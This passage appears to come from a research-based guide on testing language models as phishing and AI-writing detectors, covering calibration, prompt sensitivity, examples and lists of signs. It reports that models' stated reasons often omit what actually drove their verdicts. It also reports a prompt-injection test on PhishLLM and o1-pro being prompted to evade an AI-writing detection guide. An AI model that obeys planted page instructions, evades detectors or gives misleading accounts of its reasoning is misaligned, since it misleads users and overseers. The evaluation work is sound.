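At a threshold of 30, GPT-4o could catch at most 24/30, or 80%, of the emails by Claude. It would therefore miss at least about a fifth of them and might miss nearly all. By the same calculation, its false positive rate on legitimate emails could be as high as 73%. These limits are too wide to guide a choice of threshold, so a tester should publish the rating of every email to let readers work out both error rates at any threshold.

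The threshold matters much less for Claude. Its scores averaged 15 for legitimate emails and between 76 and 84 for each group of phishing emails. The ordinary phishing emails it flagged must have averaged more than 80, so the ten it missed were exceptions in a group it mostly rated as very suspicious. A threshold of 40 would catch any of those ten that scored in the 40s, but the averages don't show how many did.

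A tester who adjusts the threshold should choose it on one labelled set of emails and report both error rates on another. The threshold that best separates the two kinds of email in one set partly reflects chance features of that set, and will usually do worse on new emails.

The best threshold for actual use also depends on the harm that each mistake does. Suppose a model's rating is the true probability *p* that an email is phishing, a missed phishing email does harm *M*, and a false alarm does harm *F*. Flagging the email is worthwhile when the expected harm of letting it through is greater than the expected harm of flagging it:

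$$pM > (1-p)F, \quad \text{which means} \quad p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

If a missed phishing email is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold should be 10%. A threshold of 50% is right only if the two mistakes are equally harmful. But this reasoning works only if the ratings are real probabilities.

### Whether a rating of 80 means an 80% chance

A model's ratings are calibrated if, for example, 80% of the emails it rates 80 are phishing. The average of calibrated ratings must equal the percentage of phishing emails in the set, so comparing the two is a simple check. In the larger test by Heiding and colleagues, 95% of the emails were phishing, but the averages in the table imply an overall average rating of about 78 for Claude and 38 for GPT-4o. Both models' ratings were therefore too low on average, and GPT-4o's were much too low.

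This is partly because the models weren't told that nearly every email was phishing. Heiding and colleagues cite an estimate that phishing makes up about 1% of all email. If Claude's average ratings stayed the same in such an inbox, its overall average would be about 16, far too high. A model that rates each email on its own, without knowing how common phishing is, can't be calibrated for both the test set and a real inbox.

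What a rating means depends on how common phishing is among the emails being rated. Suppose that in a set with equal numbers of phishing and legitimate emails, 80% of those rated 80 are phishing. Phishing emails are then four times as likely as legitimate ones to receive that rating. If the model tells them apart equally well in an inbox with one phishing email for every 99 legitimate ones, the odds that an email rated 80 is phishing are 4 to 99, a probability of about 4%.

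Ganiuly and Smaiyl (2025), in *Trustworthiness Calibration Framework for Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, measured calibration directly. They tested GPT-4 without examples, the small model Llama 3 8B with three examples, and DeBERTa, a language model that they had trained for the task. The emails came from five collections. Their measure, expected calibration error, sorts a model's *N* answers into *M* groups by confidence and compares the confidence in each group *B* with the share of answers that were correct:

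$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\bigr|$$

If a model's average confidence in one group of answers is 90% but only 80% of them are correct, the gap is 0.10. If that group contains half of all the answers, it adds 0.05 to the total error. With ten groups, the total error was 0.030 for GPT-4, 0.034 for Llama and 0.043 for DeBERTa, so GPT-4's confidence differed from its accuracy by about three percentage points on average.

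Ganiuly and Smaiyl measured this low error after correcting GPT-4's confidence values with temperature scaling, which converts each probability to log odds, divides it by a constant and converts it back. A constant of 2, for example, turns 90% into 75%. They chose the constant that worked best on a set of labelled emails. The low error therefore shows that correcting GPT-4's confidence with labelled emails can make it trustworthy, but it is not evidence about the raw percentages that a user gets by asking.

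Good calibration doesn't guarantee useful ratings. A program that gave every email in Heiding and colleagues' larger test a rating of 95 would be almost perfectly calibrated, even though it couldn't tell phishing emails from legitimate ones. For most testers, the ratings are more useful as a ranking from least to most suspicious than as probabilities.

### Repeating and reformatting the question

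A ranking is useful only if it's reasonably stable. In tests described in Harvard Business Review, Heiding and colleagues found that the same email could score anywhere from 40% to 80% when they repeated the question. With a threshold of 50%, a model would flag that email on some runs and pass it on others. The answer also often changed when they asked, "Are you certain?"

Among the models of 2023, Claude rarely changed its answer and GPT-4 was fairly stable, but Bard and the Llama chatbot could give quite different results even after a reset. When Heiding and colleagues asked Bard several times in one conversation whether there could be anything suspicious about an email, its rating often rose by 10 to 20 points each time and eventually reached 100%, even for harmless emails. Those models are long out of date, and the researchers wrote in 2024 that language models were rapidly becoming more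 stable. A tester can easily check a new model by submitting each email several times in separate conversations and counting how often the verdict changes.

The layout of a prompt can matter as well as its wording. Sclar and colleagues showed this in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023) by changing details such as spacing, punctuation and capital letters without changing the meaning. In prompts with worked examples, these changes moved the accuracy of one Llama 2 model by as much as 76 percentage points. Using larger models or adding more examples didn't remove the problem. The 76-point difference was the most extreme case, on an open model from 2023, so it is a poor guide to how much a current model would vary. But the researchers also recommended reporting a range of results over several reasonable formats, and that is still sensible.

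Ganiuly and Smaiyl changed the emails instead of the question, replacing words with synonyms and altering the punctuation, then checked whether each model still gave the same label. GPT-4 did so for 91% of the emails, Llama for 88% and DeBERTa for 84%. GPT-4's figure fell to 84% with heavier rewording, but it was only 93% even when the two versions of an email were most similar and should have meant practically the same thing. Much of the variation at the usual level of rewording may therefore have little to do with changes in meaning. A tester can check this by also submitting the unchanged email twice, since any disagreement between those two answers can't be due to rewording.

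For a phishing test, a practical approach is to write perhaps five versions of the question before seeing any results, run them all, and report the lowest and highest value of each error rate. The versions should all ask for the same thing. Replacing "suspicious" with "phishing" changes the task, and removing any hint of danger removes the priming, so each of those changes should be tested and reported separately.

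In the 2024 version of their study, Heiding and colleagues wrote that better prompts could probably raise Claude's 97.25% further. They may well be right, but anyone who tries has to choose the prompt, like the threshold, on different emails from the ones used for the final score. Otherwise, the winning prompt may just happen to suit those 381 emails.

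## Adding examples or signs to a phishing prompt

In the email tests below, labelled examples and lists of signs lowered accuracy about as often as they raised it, even though they give the model more new information about phishing than rewording the question does.

### What a labelled example can do

The few-shot prompt for the library notice began with two labelled emails, a mailbox warning marked "phishing" and a note about lunch marked "legitimate". These examples could help a model by showing that the answer should be one word and that there are only two labels. They may also make it clear that the task is to spot fraud, which the model can already do. Or the model could learn something new from them, such as where this tester draws the line between phishing and pushy advertising.

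Researchers have tried to separate these effects by keeping the examples and changing their labels. Applied to the two emails, the changes would look like this:

| Example | Correct labels | Swapped labels | Meaningless labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox warning | phishing | legitimate | A |
| Note about lunch | legitimate | phishing | B |

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min, Lyu and colleagues gave the examples in the prompt random labels. Accuracy barely fell on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks, even for GPT-3, then one of the largest models. The examples helped more by showing the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the layout. This suggested that examples mostly cue a task the model already learned in training.

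Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) found that this was only part of the explanation. Their paper, *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, distinguishes recognising a task from learning one. Random labels allow only recognition, because they contain no rule to learn. With meaningless labels and no description of the task, the model has to work out the rule from the examples. Recognition alone gave useful scores, but only learning improved with larger models and more examples.

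In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models examples with swapped labels. Small models mostly ignored the swap and relied on their training, while large ones could follow the wrong labels. A mislabelled example may therefore reduce a stronger model's accuracy more.

Swapping the labels is also an easy check to add to a phishing test. If the score hardly changes, the examples were probably only showing the format or the task, but if it drops sharply, the model is using the labels. None of the email and link comparisons below includes this check, so we can only infer why examples helped or hurt.

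Examples can also shift a model's threshold for flagging a message as phishing. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues found in *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) that GPT-3 favoured whichever label appeared most often among the examples, and whichever came near the end. If a newer model has the same bias, a prompt with four phishing examples and one legitimate one will make it flag more messages, whatever the examples contain.

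### Three prompts on 100 emails

Eilertsen and colleagues tested four models on 100 hand-labelled emails set aside until the end of the project. The basic prompt asked whether the email was malicious. The second prompt added four categories of phishing with short rules for recognising them, and the third also asked the model to name the category. The researchers ran each prompt with and without worked examples.

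| Prompt | Examples | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Phi-4 (14B) | Qwen (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic question | No | 97% | 96% | 90% | 44% |
| Basic question | Yes | 97% | 92% | 92% | 2% |
| With categories and rules | No | 93% | 95% | 91% | 45% |
| With categories and rules | Yes | 92% | 92% | 88% | 0% |
| Model also names the category | No | 94% | 89% | 93% | 25% |
| Model also names the category | Yes | 92% | 94% | 89% | 0% |

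Excluding Qwen, the table has nine comparisons of the same prompt with and without examples. Accuracy was lower with examples in six, higher in two and the same in one. On average, prompts with examples classified about one fewer email in 100 correctly. That difference could easily be chance, but the results don't support the idea that examples generally help.

The choice of examples may have contributed. The paper describes them as two complete phishing emails per category and mentions no legitimate ones. If every example was labeled "phishing", the models may have become too ready to flag emails as phishing. The published results give only overall accuracy, so they don't show whether the extra mistakes were false alarms or missed phishing.

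Qwen scored 2% mostly because its answers were in the wrong format. If half of the answers the researchers could read were correct, they could read only about four of the 100.

Qwen's 44% without examples is harder to interpret. The paper doesn't state how many of the emails were phishing, but the accuracy figures for naming the category are all multiples of 1/43, which implies 43 phishing emails and 57 legitimate ones. A model that flagged every email would therefore score 43%, close to Qwen's result, but a mix of correct verdicts and unreadable ones could also produce 44%.

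It's odd that the examples ruined the format, since examples are one of the best ways to show it. But each one was a whole email, and a small model may stop following the instructions in a long prompt or continue the series of emails instead of answering. The researchers also suggest that prompt length and model size might matter.

The categories had mixed effects too. They describe whether an attack reaches its victim through an attachment, a link, or another service such as a phone call, with "other" for the rest. The rule for links covers emails whose main goal is to get the reader to "click here" or follow any link. Many newsletters also fit that rule, as would the library notice if it had a link for renewing the book. When the researchers added these rules to the basic prompt, GPT-4o-mini lost four points, Claude lost one, and Phi-4 gained one.

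Examples could have helped most with naming the category, because the researchers had adapted the categories themselves from a standard catalogue of attacks. With examples, GPT-4o-mini named the category correctly in 41 of 43 cases, up from 37. But even on this task the other two models did worse with examples, with Claude falling from 38 to 34 and Phi-4 from 37 to 33.

### Why examples have worked better on links

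Hasan and BusiReddyGari got much more encouraging results with web addresses. They tested three models on 5,000 phishing and 5,000 legitimate addresses, with no examples and then with six. Accuracy rose from 87.5% to 90.5% for GPT-4o, from 87.6% to 92.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 89.1% to 94.1% for Grok-3.

The published precision and recall for this test count "legitimate" as the positive answer. Converting them gives the rates used in the rest of this discussion:

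| Model | Phishing caught, no examples | Phishing caught, six examples | Legitimate flagged, no examples | Legitimate flagged, six examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 88% | 8% | 7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 88% | 90% | 13% | 5% |
| Grok-3 | 81% | 95% | 3% | 7% |

With examples in the prompt, Grok-3 caught far more phishing links but also flagged more legitimate ones, as it would with a lower threshold. GPT-4o and Claude improved on both rates, though Claude mainly improved by flagging fewer legitimate links. A change of threshold alone can't improve both rates, so the examples must have helped these two models tell phishing links from legitimate ones.

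The benefit looks less dependable in a second test, which used 1,000 links, only 10% of them phishing, and gave the models one, three or nine examples. The published averages imply that a single example roughly doubled GPT-4o's false positive rate, from 9% to 17%, but cut Grok-3's from about 4% to under 1%. With three or nine examples, Grok-3 flagged more legitimate links than it did with none, and its accuracy fell from 94.5% to 91.5% with three and 92.4% with nine. These figures contradict the paper's conclusion that examples consistently improved the results.

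Nasution, Monika and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking 21 Open-Source Large Language Models for Phishing Link Detection*, ran a broader comparison on 500 phishing and 500 legitimate links. They report F1, which combines the true positive rate *R* with precision *P*, the share of flagged links that really are phishing:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Llama 3.3 70B with examples had the best result. It caught 95.8% of the phishing links with a precision of 87.1%, for an F1 of 91.2%, but wrongly flagged about 71 of the 500 legitimate links (14%). F1 can make a weak model look good, because flagging every link in this balanced set would score 67%.

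The average F1 across the 21 models was 82.3% without examples and 82.6% with them. Thirteen models improved and eight got worse. Phi-3 14B changed the most, falling by more than 11 points. In their abstract, Nasution and colleagues describe examples as consistently the best approach, but an average gain of 0.3 points doesn't justify that. They are more careful in their discussion, where they warn against assuming that examples are always best.

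The evidence that examples help with links comes mainly from three commercial models on one balanced dataset. If the difference from emails is real, the simplest explanation is that the commercial models had more room to improve on links. They started at 88% or 89%, while the two commercial models in the email test started at 96% and 97%. Another possible explanation is that links are short, so six of them barely lengthen the prompt.

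The examples may also have shown the models how the dataset was put together. If most of its legitimate links are plain home pages and most of its phishing links have long paths, a few examples could reveal this, and the score would rise without the model getting better at spotting phishing elsewhere. Taking the examples from a different dataset would test this explanation.

The answer format probably mattered too. Hasan and BusiReddyGari asked for 0 if a link was phishing and 1 if it was legitimate, although many datasets use 1 for phishing. The instructions defined these labels, but examples would have reinforced them.

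They also left out any answer they couldn't read, and Nasution and colleagues searched longer answers for words such as "phishing" and "safe". Both methods penalise badly formatted answers less than the one that gave Qwen 2% on emails. On links, a Qwen model of the same size fell only from 82% to 76% when given examples. A tester who wants to know whether examples improve judgement should count unreadable answers separately. Otherwise, the comparison will partly measure formatting.

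### A list of signs on 5,800 emails

Nicklas, Ventulett and Conrad provide the most direct evidence about lists of signs in *Enhancing Phishing Email Detection with Context-Augmented Open Large Language Models* (2024). They tested 11 open models on 2,900 phishing emails and 2,900 legitimate ones. In the first prompt, they told the model that it was an expert in detecting phishing and asked for a verdict without an explanation. In the second, they added a list of signs, including an impersonal greeting, urgent calls for action and requests for personal information such as bank details.

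The list raised accuracy for five models and lowered it for six:

| Model | Role prompt | Role prompt with list | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50.4% | 51.1% | +0.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53.8% | 51.4% | −2.4 |
| OpenChat 7B | 91.2% | 84.1% | −7.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 86.0% | 89.4% | +3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 77.8% | −9.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 92.9% | 94.3% | +1.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 94.7% | 92.0% | −2.7 |
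| Mistral Small 22B | 94.5% | 92.9% | −1.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 95.5% | 96.0% | +0.5 |
| Command R 35B | 90.4% | 91.7% | +1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92.8% | 91.3% | −1.6 |

With 5,800 emails, the larger changes are unlikely to be chance. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell by about ten points when the prompt included the list. According to the paper's specificity figures, the share of legitimate emails it passed rose from 91% to 99%, so the share of phishing it caught must have dropped from about 85% to 56%. The list apparently made the model less likely to flag any email, perhaps because it treated the signs as requirements and passed emails that showed only one or two. One might expect the opposite from the library notice, where a list supplies extra reasons for suspicion.

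The same researchers got the opposite result in a short abstract, *Enhancing Phishing Email Detection with Context-Augmented Open-Source Large Language Models*. They tested seven models, most of them older, on emails from the same two sources. The list helped most models, especially those that had scored close to 50% without it. Llama 3 8B rose from 51% to 67%, whereas its successor, Llama 3.1 8B, fell from 88% to 78% in the longer paper.

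A score of about 50% on a balanced set often means that a model is giving nearly everything the same label. A list of signs could help such a model by making the task clearer. Llama 3.1 8B could already do the task without the list, so it had less to gain. This would explain why an addition that helps one version of a model can harm the next, and is a good reason to repeat the comparison whenever the model changes.

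Nicklas and colleagues also chose new examples for each email. A program searched a store of phishing emails for the five passages most similar to the email, each up to 200 characters long, and put them in the prompt. Compared with the role prompt alone, this raised accuracy for seven models and lowered it for four. Llama 3.1 70B reached 96.2%, the best result in the study, but Llama 3.1 8B fell to 66.2%.

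Those gains are hard to interpret because the store consisted of the phishing emails from the test. The program never retrieved the email that the model was judging, but phishing campaigns often send many near-identical messages, so the model may have seen an almost exact copy with its correct label. A company with a large archive of reported phishing could use the same method, but it wouldn't have a close match for a new campaign.

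The dataset also limits what the absolute scores can show. The phishing emails date from 2022 to 2024, while the legitimate ones come from a collection published in 2010. A model could use signs of age to tell them apart. This affects every prompt, so it matters less when comparing prompts.

### Replacing a list of brands with the model's own knowledge

A detector may need more information than the signs of phishing. To identify a fake bank page, for example, it also needs the bank's real web address. Many detectors for phishing websites use a list that links each brand's logo to its real addresses, and they flag any page that shows the logo but has a different address. This method doesn't work for brands that aren't on the list.

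Liu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Less Defined Knowledge and More True Alarms*, replaced this list with a language model. Their system, PhishLLM, finds the logo in a screenshot of a web page. Other programs read any text in the logo and describe the logo's appearance, for instance as a white letter "t" on a pink background. GPT-3.5 then names the brand's web address, here t-mobile.com.

Because the model may be wrong or invent an address, PhishLLM searches for images of the logo for that address and compares them with the logo on the page. If the logos match but the page has a different address, PhishLLM checks whether the page asks for passwords or other sensitive information, following likely login buttons if necessary. Before raising an alarm, it generally also checks whether Google has indexed the page's domain, since a company may own several genuine addresses.

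On 3,640 popular websites, the model used its own knowledge to identify the brand 65% of the time, compared with 5% for a list of 277 brands. It identified 70% on less popular sites, so its knowledge wasn't limited to famous names. The search-engine check was still essential because, without it, the model named more brands correctly but only 78% of the addresses it gave were right.

The whole PhishLLM system caught 75% of 6,075 phishing sites and raised no false alarms on 6,075 legitimate ones. Two detectors with fixed lists caught 44% and 34%. When another program expanded their lists automatically through web searches, the detectors caught 74% and 69%. On this test, the language model therefore caught many more sites than detectors with short lists but only slightly more than those with expanding lists, though it was faster and cheaper than the latter.

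The difference was larger on newly registered or updated sites. Liu and colleagues collected 90,000 of these over 30 days, and PhishLLM found 1,340 that human experts confirmed as phishing. The two detectors with fixed lists found 178 and 107. In a smaller test, PhishLLM found 132 phishing sites, and a detector with an automatically expanding list found 72.

PhishLLM still uses examples and written instructions. When the researchers asked for a brand's address without giving a clear template, the model might reply with a few sentences about a web-hosting company and never give the address. One worked example fixed the format, and the system couldn't have worked without it. Another example showed the model how to look for words about sensitive data and then for words about logging in, which amounts to a short indicator list. Without this reasoning, the model recognised 82% of password-requesting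 pages, down from 92%.

A plain instruction had an even larger effect when the researchers hid commands to the model in the pages. The model still recognised 91% of the pages that asked for sensitive information when markers around the page's text told it to ignore any instructions inside, compared with 3% without the markers.

Newer models can identify the brand a phishing site imitates directly from a screenshot. Ji and Kim (2025), in *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?*, collected 19,131 phishing sites from 2024 and asked seven models which brands the sites imitated. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash were right 93% to 95% of the time. Adding one example to the prompt, a Chase bank logo with the correct answer, didn't consistently help.

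Ji and Kim also extended the brand lists of two older detectors to cover more of the brands in their test. One then caught 43% of the phishing sites, up from 35%, and the other caught 32%, up from 28%. Both still missed more than half, so gaps in the lists explained only some of the misses. GPT-4.1 caught 94% when it received the address, the page's code and a screenshot, but it answered "uncertain" for 22% of the 243 legitimate sites.

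In an email test without a list of signs, replacing all addresses with placeholders stops the model from using what it has learned about companies' real addresses. If the tester leaves the addresses in but doesn't check the model's claims about them, the model may raise false alarms about genuine addresses it doesn't recognize.

### Whether the reasons match the verdict

When asked why it flagged an email, a model usually gives a reason, but even a sensible reason can leave out what changed the answer. For example, the model might cite the email's demand for a quick reply when something else affected the verdict. Asking a model for its reasons, instead of giving it a list of signs, therefore may not show a tester which signs it uses.

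In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) rearranged the multiple-choice examples in a prompt so that the right answer was always A. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then chose A more often, even when A was wrong, and gave plausible reasons that didn't mention the pattern. If every example in a phishing prompt is phishing, a model might similarly flag the library notice because of the examples but give the deadline as its reason.

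Models that reason at length before answering also often fail to mention what influenced their answers. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested models on questions that contained hints about the answer. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time.

Kuikel, Piplai and Aggarwal (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Phishing Detection, Self-Consistency, Faithfulness, and Explainability*, looked at phishing emails specifically. They hid different combinations of words in each email and measured how much every word affected the verdict. They did the same for the explanation, then compared the two sets of effects. If word *j* has effect *v* on the verdict and *e* on the explanation, the score is

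$$\text{CC-SHAP} = \frac{\sum_j v_j e_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j v_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j e_j^2}}$$

A score of 1 means that each word had the same relative influence on the verdict and the explanation. If three words have effects of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on the verdict but 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 on the explanation, the score is about 0.46. It falls below 1 because the word that mattered most to the verdict mattered least to the explanation.

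The researchers applied this to 20 phishing and 20 legitimate emails with three small open models:

| Model | Score on phishing emails | Phishing caught | Legitimate passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.97 | 40% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.95 | 30% | 100% |
| WizardLM-2 7B | 0.12 | 80% | 95% |

The two models whose explanations best matched their verdicts missed most of the phishing. One email claimed to be a security survey from Chase but came from an unrelated address. Llama 2 wrongly called it legitimate, partly because the sender's name matched the bank named in the subject line. It scored 0.99 for the match between verdict and explanation, so the explanation may well have reflected how the model reached its verdict.

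With only 40 emails and three small models, this is weak evidence about how accuracy and honest explanation are related in general. The measure shows which words influenced the explanation, but not whether the explanation mentions them, so a model can score high and still give a misleading reason.

Eilertsen and colleagues took a simpler approach and read some of the reasons their models gave. They found that the reasons matched signs of phishing in the emails, which they took as evidence that the models weren't just relying on surface features. But this only shows that the reasons describe the emails accurately, because an explanation can include a real deadline that had no effect on the model's verdict. Phi-4 and Claude also left the explanation blank for up to a third of the emails because of formatting problems, and the explanations they did give may not have been typical.

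Ji and Kim had Gemini summarise the reasons models gave for their wrong verdicts, and concluded that false alarms mostly came from oversensitivity to requests for data. This is plausible, since legitimate login pages request data too, but the method depends on the stated reasons being the real ones.

Asking for reasons can also change the verdict. When Nasution and colleagues told their 21 models to think step by step before judging a link, average F1 fell from 82% to 59%. After reasoning, many models flagged almost everything, and some answers may have been too long for the researchers' program to read correctly. They report that in earlier work by Trad and Chehab on the same links, step-by-step reasoning had helped GPT-3.5 and Claude 2. A tester who wants both an accurate score and an explanation should therefore collect the verdicts in one run and ask for reasons in another, or at least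 check that the verdicts agree.

The most convincing way to test a stated reason is to change the email. If a model says it flagged the library notice because of the 6 pm deadline, the tester can remove the deadline and ask again in a new conversation. If the verdict changes, but removing an unrelated detail of similar length doesn't change it, the deadline probably mattered. If the verdict stays the same, the deadline may have had no influence, or the late fee and the request to log in may have been enough without it. Removing these details one at a time, and then together, would help show which explanation is right.

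## Adding a guide to the signs of AI writing

Adding a guide to the signs of AI writing has had uneven effects, as the phishing lists did. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, asked GPT-4o and o1, two OpenAI models from 2024, whether a person or a language model had written each of 300 articles. GPT-4o identified slightly more of the AI-written articles with a guide in the prompt, while o1 identified far fewer. No one appears to have published a repeat of this comparison with models from 2026.

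### How the test worked

The 150 human-written articles came from eight American publications, including the Associated Press, the New York Times and National Geographic. For each one, the researchers gave a language model the title, subtitle, publication and approximate length and asked it to write an article, so each AI-written article had a human-written counterpart on the same subject. This pairing avoids the problem with Heiding and colleagues' authorship ratings, where every AI-written email was also phishing.

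The articles came in five batches of 60, half of them AI-written. GPT-4o wrote the AI articles in the first batch and Claude 3.5 Sonnet those in the second. For the third, GPT-4o wrote the articles and then paraphrased them sentence by sentence. A stronger version of o1, called o1-pro, wrote those in the fourth and fifth. For the fifth, it was told to make the articles look human, which the researchers call humanization.

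The guide came from five experienced human readers who had judged the first four batches. The researchers paid each of them $45 for a list of the clues they looked for, then sorted the clues under headings such as vocabulary, tone and conclusions. According to the guide, AI-written articles overuse words like "delve" and "tapestry", end with a neat summary and avoid controversial topics. It lists well over 100 typical AI words and phrases, some so ordinary ("health", "community", "improve") that they must appear in many human-written articles.

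### Opposite effects on two models

This table shows how many of the 30 AI-written articles in each batch the models caught when they simply had to give a verdict.

| Author of the AI articles | GPT-4o, no guide | GPT-4o, guide | o1, no guide | o1, guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 30 | 28 | 28 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28 | 29 | 20 | 9 |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 30 | 30 | 29 | 29 |
| o1-pro | 17 | 24 | 12 | 4 |
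| o1-pro, humanized | 2 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| All AI-written articles (of 150) | 107 | 114 | 95 | 70 |
| Human-written articles wrongly flagged (of 150) | 10 | 13 | 8 | 0 |

With the guide, GPT-4o's true positive rate rose from 71.3% to 76.0%, and its false positive rate rose from 6.7% to 8.7%. It caught seven more AI-written articles and mislabeled three more human-written ones, changes small enough to be due to chance. Nearly all the improvement came from the o1-pro articles, since GPT-4o already caught almost all the AI-written articles in the first three batches.

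The guide had a larger effect on o1, whose true positive rate fell from 63.3% to 46.7%. On the articles by Claude, the rate fell from 66.6% to 30.0%. The paper gives overall rates of 42.2% and 36.7% for o1, but these don't match its results for the separate batches, so the rates here come from the batches.

With the guide, o1 also stopped flagging human-written articles. It flagged fewer articles of both kinds, as it would with a higher threshold, whereas GPT-4o flagged slightly more of both. The models returned labels instead of ratings, so we can't tell whether the guide made either of them better or worse at distinguishing AI-written articles from human-written ones.

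o1 may have been cautious because the prompt told the models to answer "based on the information in the provided guide". If o1 took this literally, it may have judged any article human-written unless it showed enough of the listed signs. Two of the four batches of articles used to write the guide were by GPT-4o, and o1 still caught nearly all of those articles. It missed many by Claude and o1-pro, which may have shown fewer of the signs. A list of phishing signs had much the same effect on Llama 3.1 8B.

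A university might even prefer o1 with the guide, because it wrongly flagged none of 150 human-written articles. But a model that wrongly flags 2% of human-written articles could also produce that result about one time in 20, and the university would miss more than half of the AI-written work.

The no-guide prompt, as printed in the paper, tells the model that it will receive "an AI detection guide", although none follows. If the researchers ran it in that form, the mention of a guide may have encouraged the models to think of typical signs themselves, which would make the guide look less useful than it is.

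### The choice of baseline

Russell and colleagues also ran both prompts with an extra instruction to describe the article's human or AI features before giving a verdict. Without the guide, this instruction cut GPT-4o's true positive rate from 71.3% to 42.0%. With the guide and the instruction, the rate was 78.0%. The guide therefore raised the rate by 36 points when the prompt included the instruction, but by only 5 points when it didn't. The larger figure could mislead if quoted alone, because GPT-4o did nearly as well with neither the guide nor the instruction.

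GPT-4o may have treated the good features of a competent news article, such as clear structure and a confident tone, as evidence of a human author until the guide described them as signs of AI writing. Its false positive rate also rose from 2% to 10%, which fits this explanation. The guide lowered o1's true positive rate here too, from 54.0% to 45.3%.

The version of the detecting model also made a large difference. Russell and colleagues tried the plain question on the August 2024 release of GPT-4o and on the November release that produced the results above. The August release caught only 46% of the AI-written articles, 25 percentage points less than the November release. A tester who reports only "GPT-4o" could therefore leave out a detail that affects the results more than adding a guide to the prompt does.

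Purpose-built detectors provide a comparison on the same articles. Pangram, a commercial classifier, caught 98.0% of the AI-written articles and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the rest. GPTZero, another commercial product, caught 85.3% and wrongly flagged 0.7%. Binoculars, a free method that compares perplexities from two language models, caught 66.7% and wrongly flagged 1.3%. GPT-4o, when asked a plain question, caught somewhat more than Binoculars but wrongly flagged about five times as many articles.

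### A guide based on the test articles

The five readers supplied their clues after judging the first four batches, and the researchers then tested the guide on those same batches. Nobody had told the readers which of their answers were right, so the guide wasn't built from the correct answers. But their majority verdict was correct for 239 of the 240 articles, so the clues suited this material very well. One of the guide's examples of a typical AI opening describes a London audience gathering on December 8, 1660, which reads like a line from one particular article.

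With the guide, GPT-4o caught 113 of the 120 AI-written articles in these four batches, up from 105 without it. That gain is small, and a guide would probably add even less on articles its writers had never read.

The fifth batch has the opposite bias, because o1-pro had the guide when it wrote those articles. The researchers also gave it examples of human and AI articles, and told it to avoid every sign in the guide and make the result undetectable even to readers who had the guide. GPT-4o with the guide caught one of the 30 articles, and o1 caught none. These results show how the guide performs on text written to evade it, but not how it would perform on ordinary text from o1-pro.

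Without the guide, GPT-4o caught only two of the humanized articles and o1 caught six. Since avoiding the listed signs also worked against models that had no list, the models were probably relying on many of the same signs. Leaving the list out of the prompt therefore offers little protection against a writer who knows which signs detectors use.

A fairer test would use one set of articles to write the guide and another to evaluate it, preferably including text from a model that the guide's writers had never encountered.

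### Five readers without a list

The human readers had no guide, training or feedback. Their majority verdict was wrong about only one of the 300 articles, a piece by o1-pro on the search for a hidden planet, which most of them took to be human-written. It was right about all 30 humanized articles.

The researchers chose these readers for their ability, though. One had done exceptionally well in a pilot. The other four came from ten applicants with experience of editing AI-written text. They had to pass a trial of five difficult articles and then classify at least 90% of the first batch correctly. Their success on the first batch partly reflects that selection, but the other 240 articles are a fair test.

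Four people who rarely or never used language models for writing did no better than guessing. They caught 57% of the AI-written articles in the first batch and wrongly flagged 52% of the human-written ones, yet they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5 on average. They took almost any fancy word as a sign of AI, and they expected people to write more grammatically than models, when the reverse was true. If a tester writes a list of signs of AI writing from intuition, some of them may be more common in human writing.

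Even the experienced readers were much less reliable individually. One took contractions and slang as signs of a human author. This worked until o1-pro began using them, after which the reader caught only five of the 30 o1-pro articles and none of the humanized ones. Another relied heavily on typical AI words and wrongly flagged nine human-written articles in the Claude batch. The majority did well because the readers paid attention to different things. Only one noticed, for instance, that models reused the same names. About two-thirds of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude mentioned an Emily or a Sarah.

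The models with the guide had these readers' clues in writing but still couldn't match the readers. The readers could also pick up new signs as they read, while a written guide stays the same until someone revises it. For example, they noticed that people in the humanized articles had titles such as "Dr." and "Prof." far more often than people in human journalism.

The comparison favours the people somewhat, because it compares five people's votes with one answer from a model. Russell and colleagues suggest letting models vote too. But five runs of the same model are likely to make the same mistakes, so voting would probably help less than it did for five people with different habits. People are also expensive. The researchers paid about $2.82 each time a reader judged an article, while all the tests with the November release of GPT-4o cost about $25.

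### One guideline at a time

A tester can ask about each sign separately instead of putting a whole guide into one prompt. In *AGENT-X*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) built a detector that does this. They gathered guidelines from academic papers and online communities and grouped them by meaning, style and structure. One guideline about structure is that people vary the rhythm of their sentences more than models do.

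The system first identifies the subject and style of a text and selects suitable guidelines. For a medical abstract, it would use the guidelines on clarity but not those on emotional expression. It then asks a language model, DeepSeek-V3, to judge the text by one guideline at a time. A final prompt combines the verdicts with the reasons and confidence given for each.

Each guideline prompt runs in five versions, which ask the model to be anything from very cautious to very confident. If *μ* is the average confidence over the five answers and *σ* is their standard deviation, a measure of how much they vary, the adjusted confidence is

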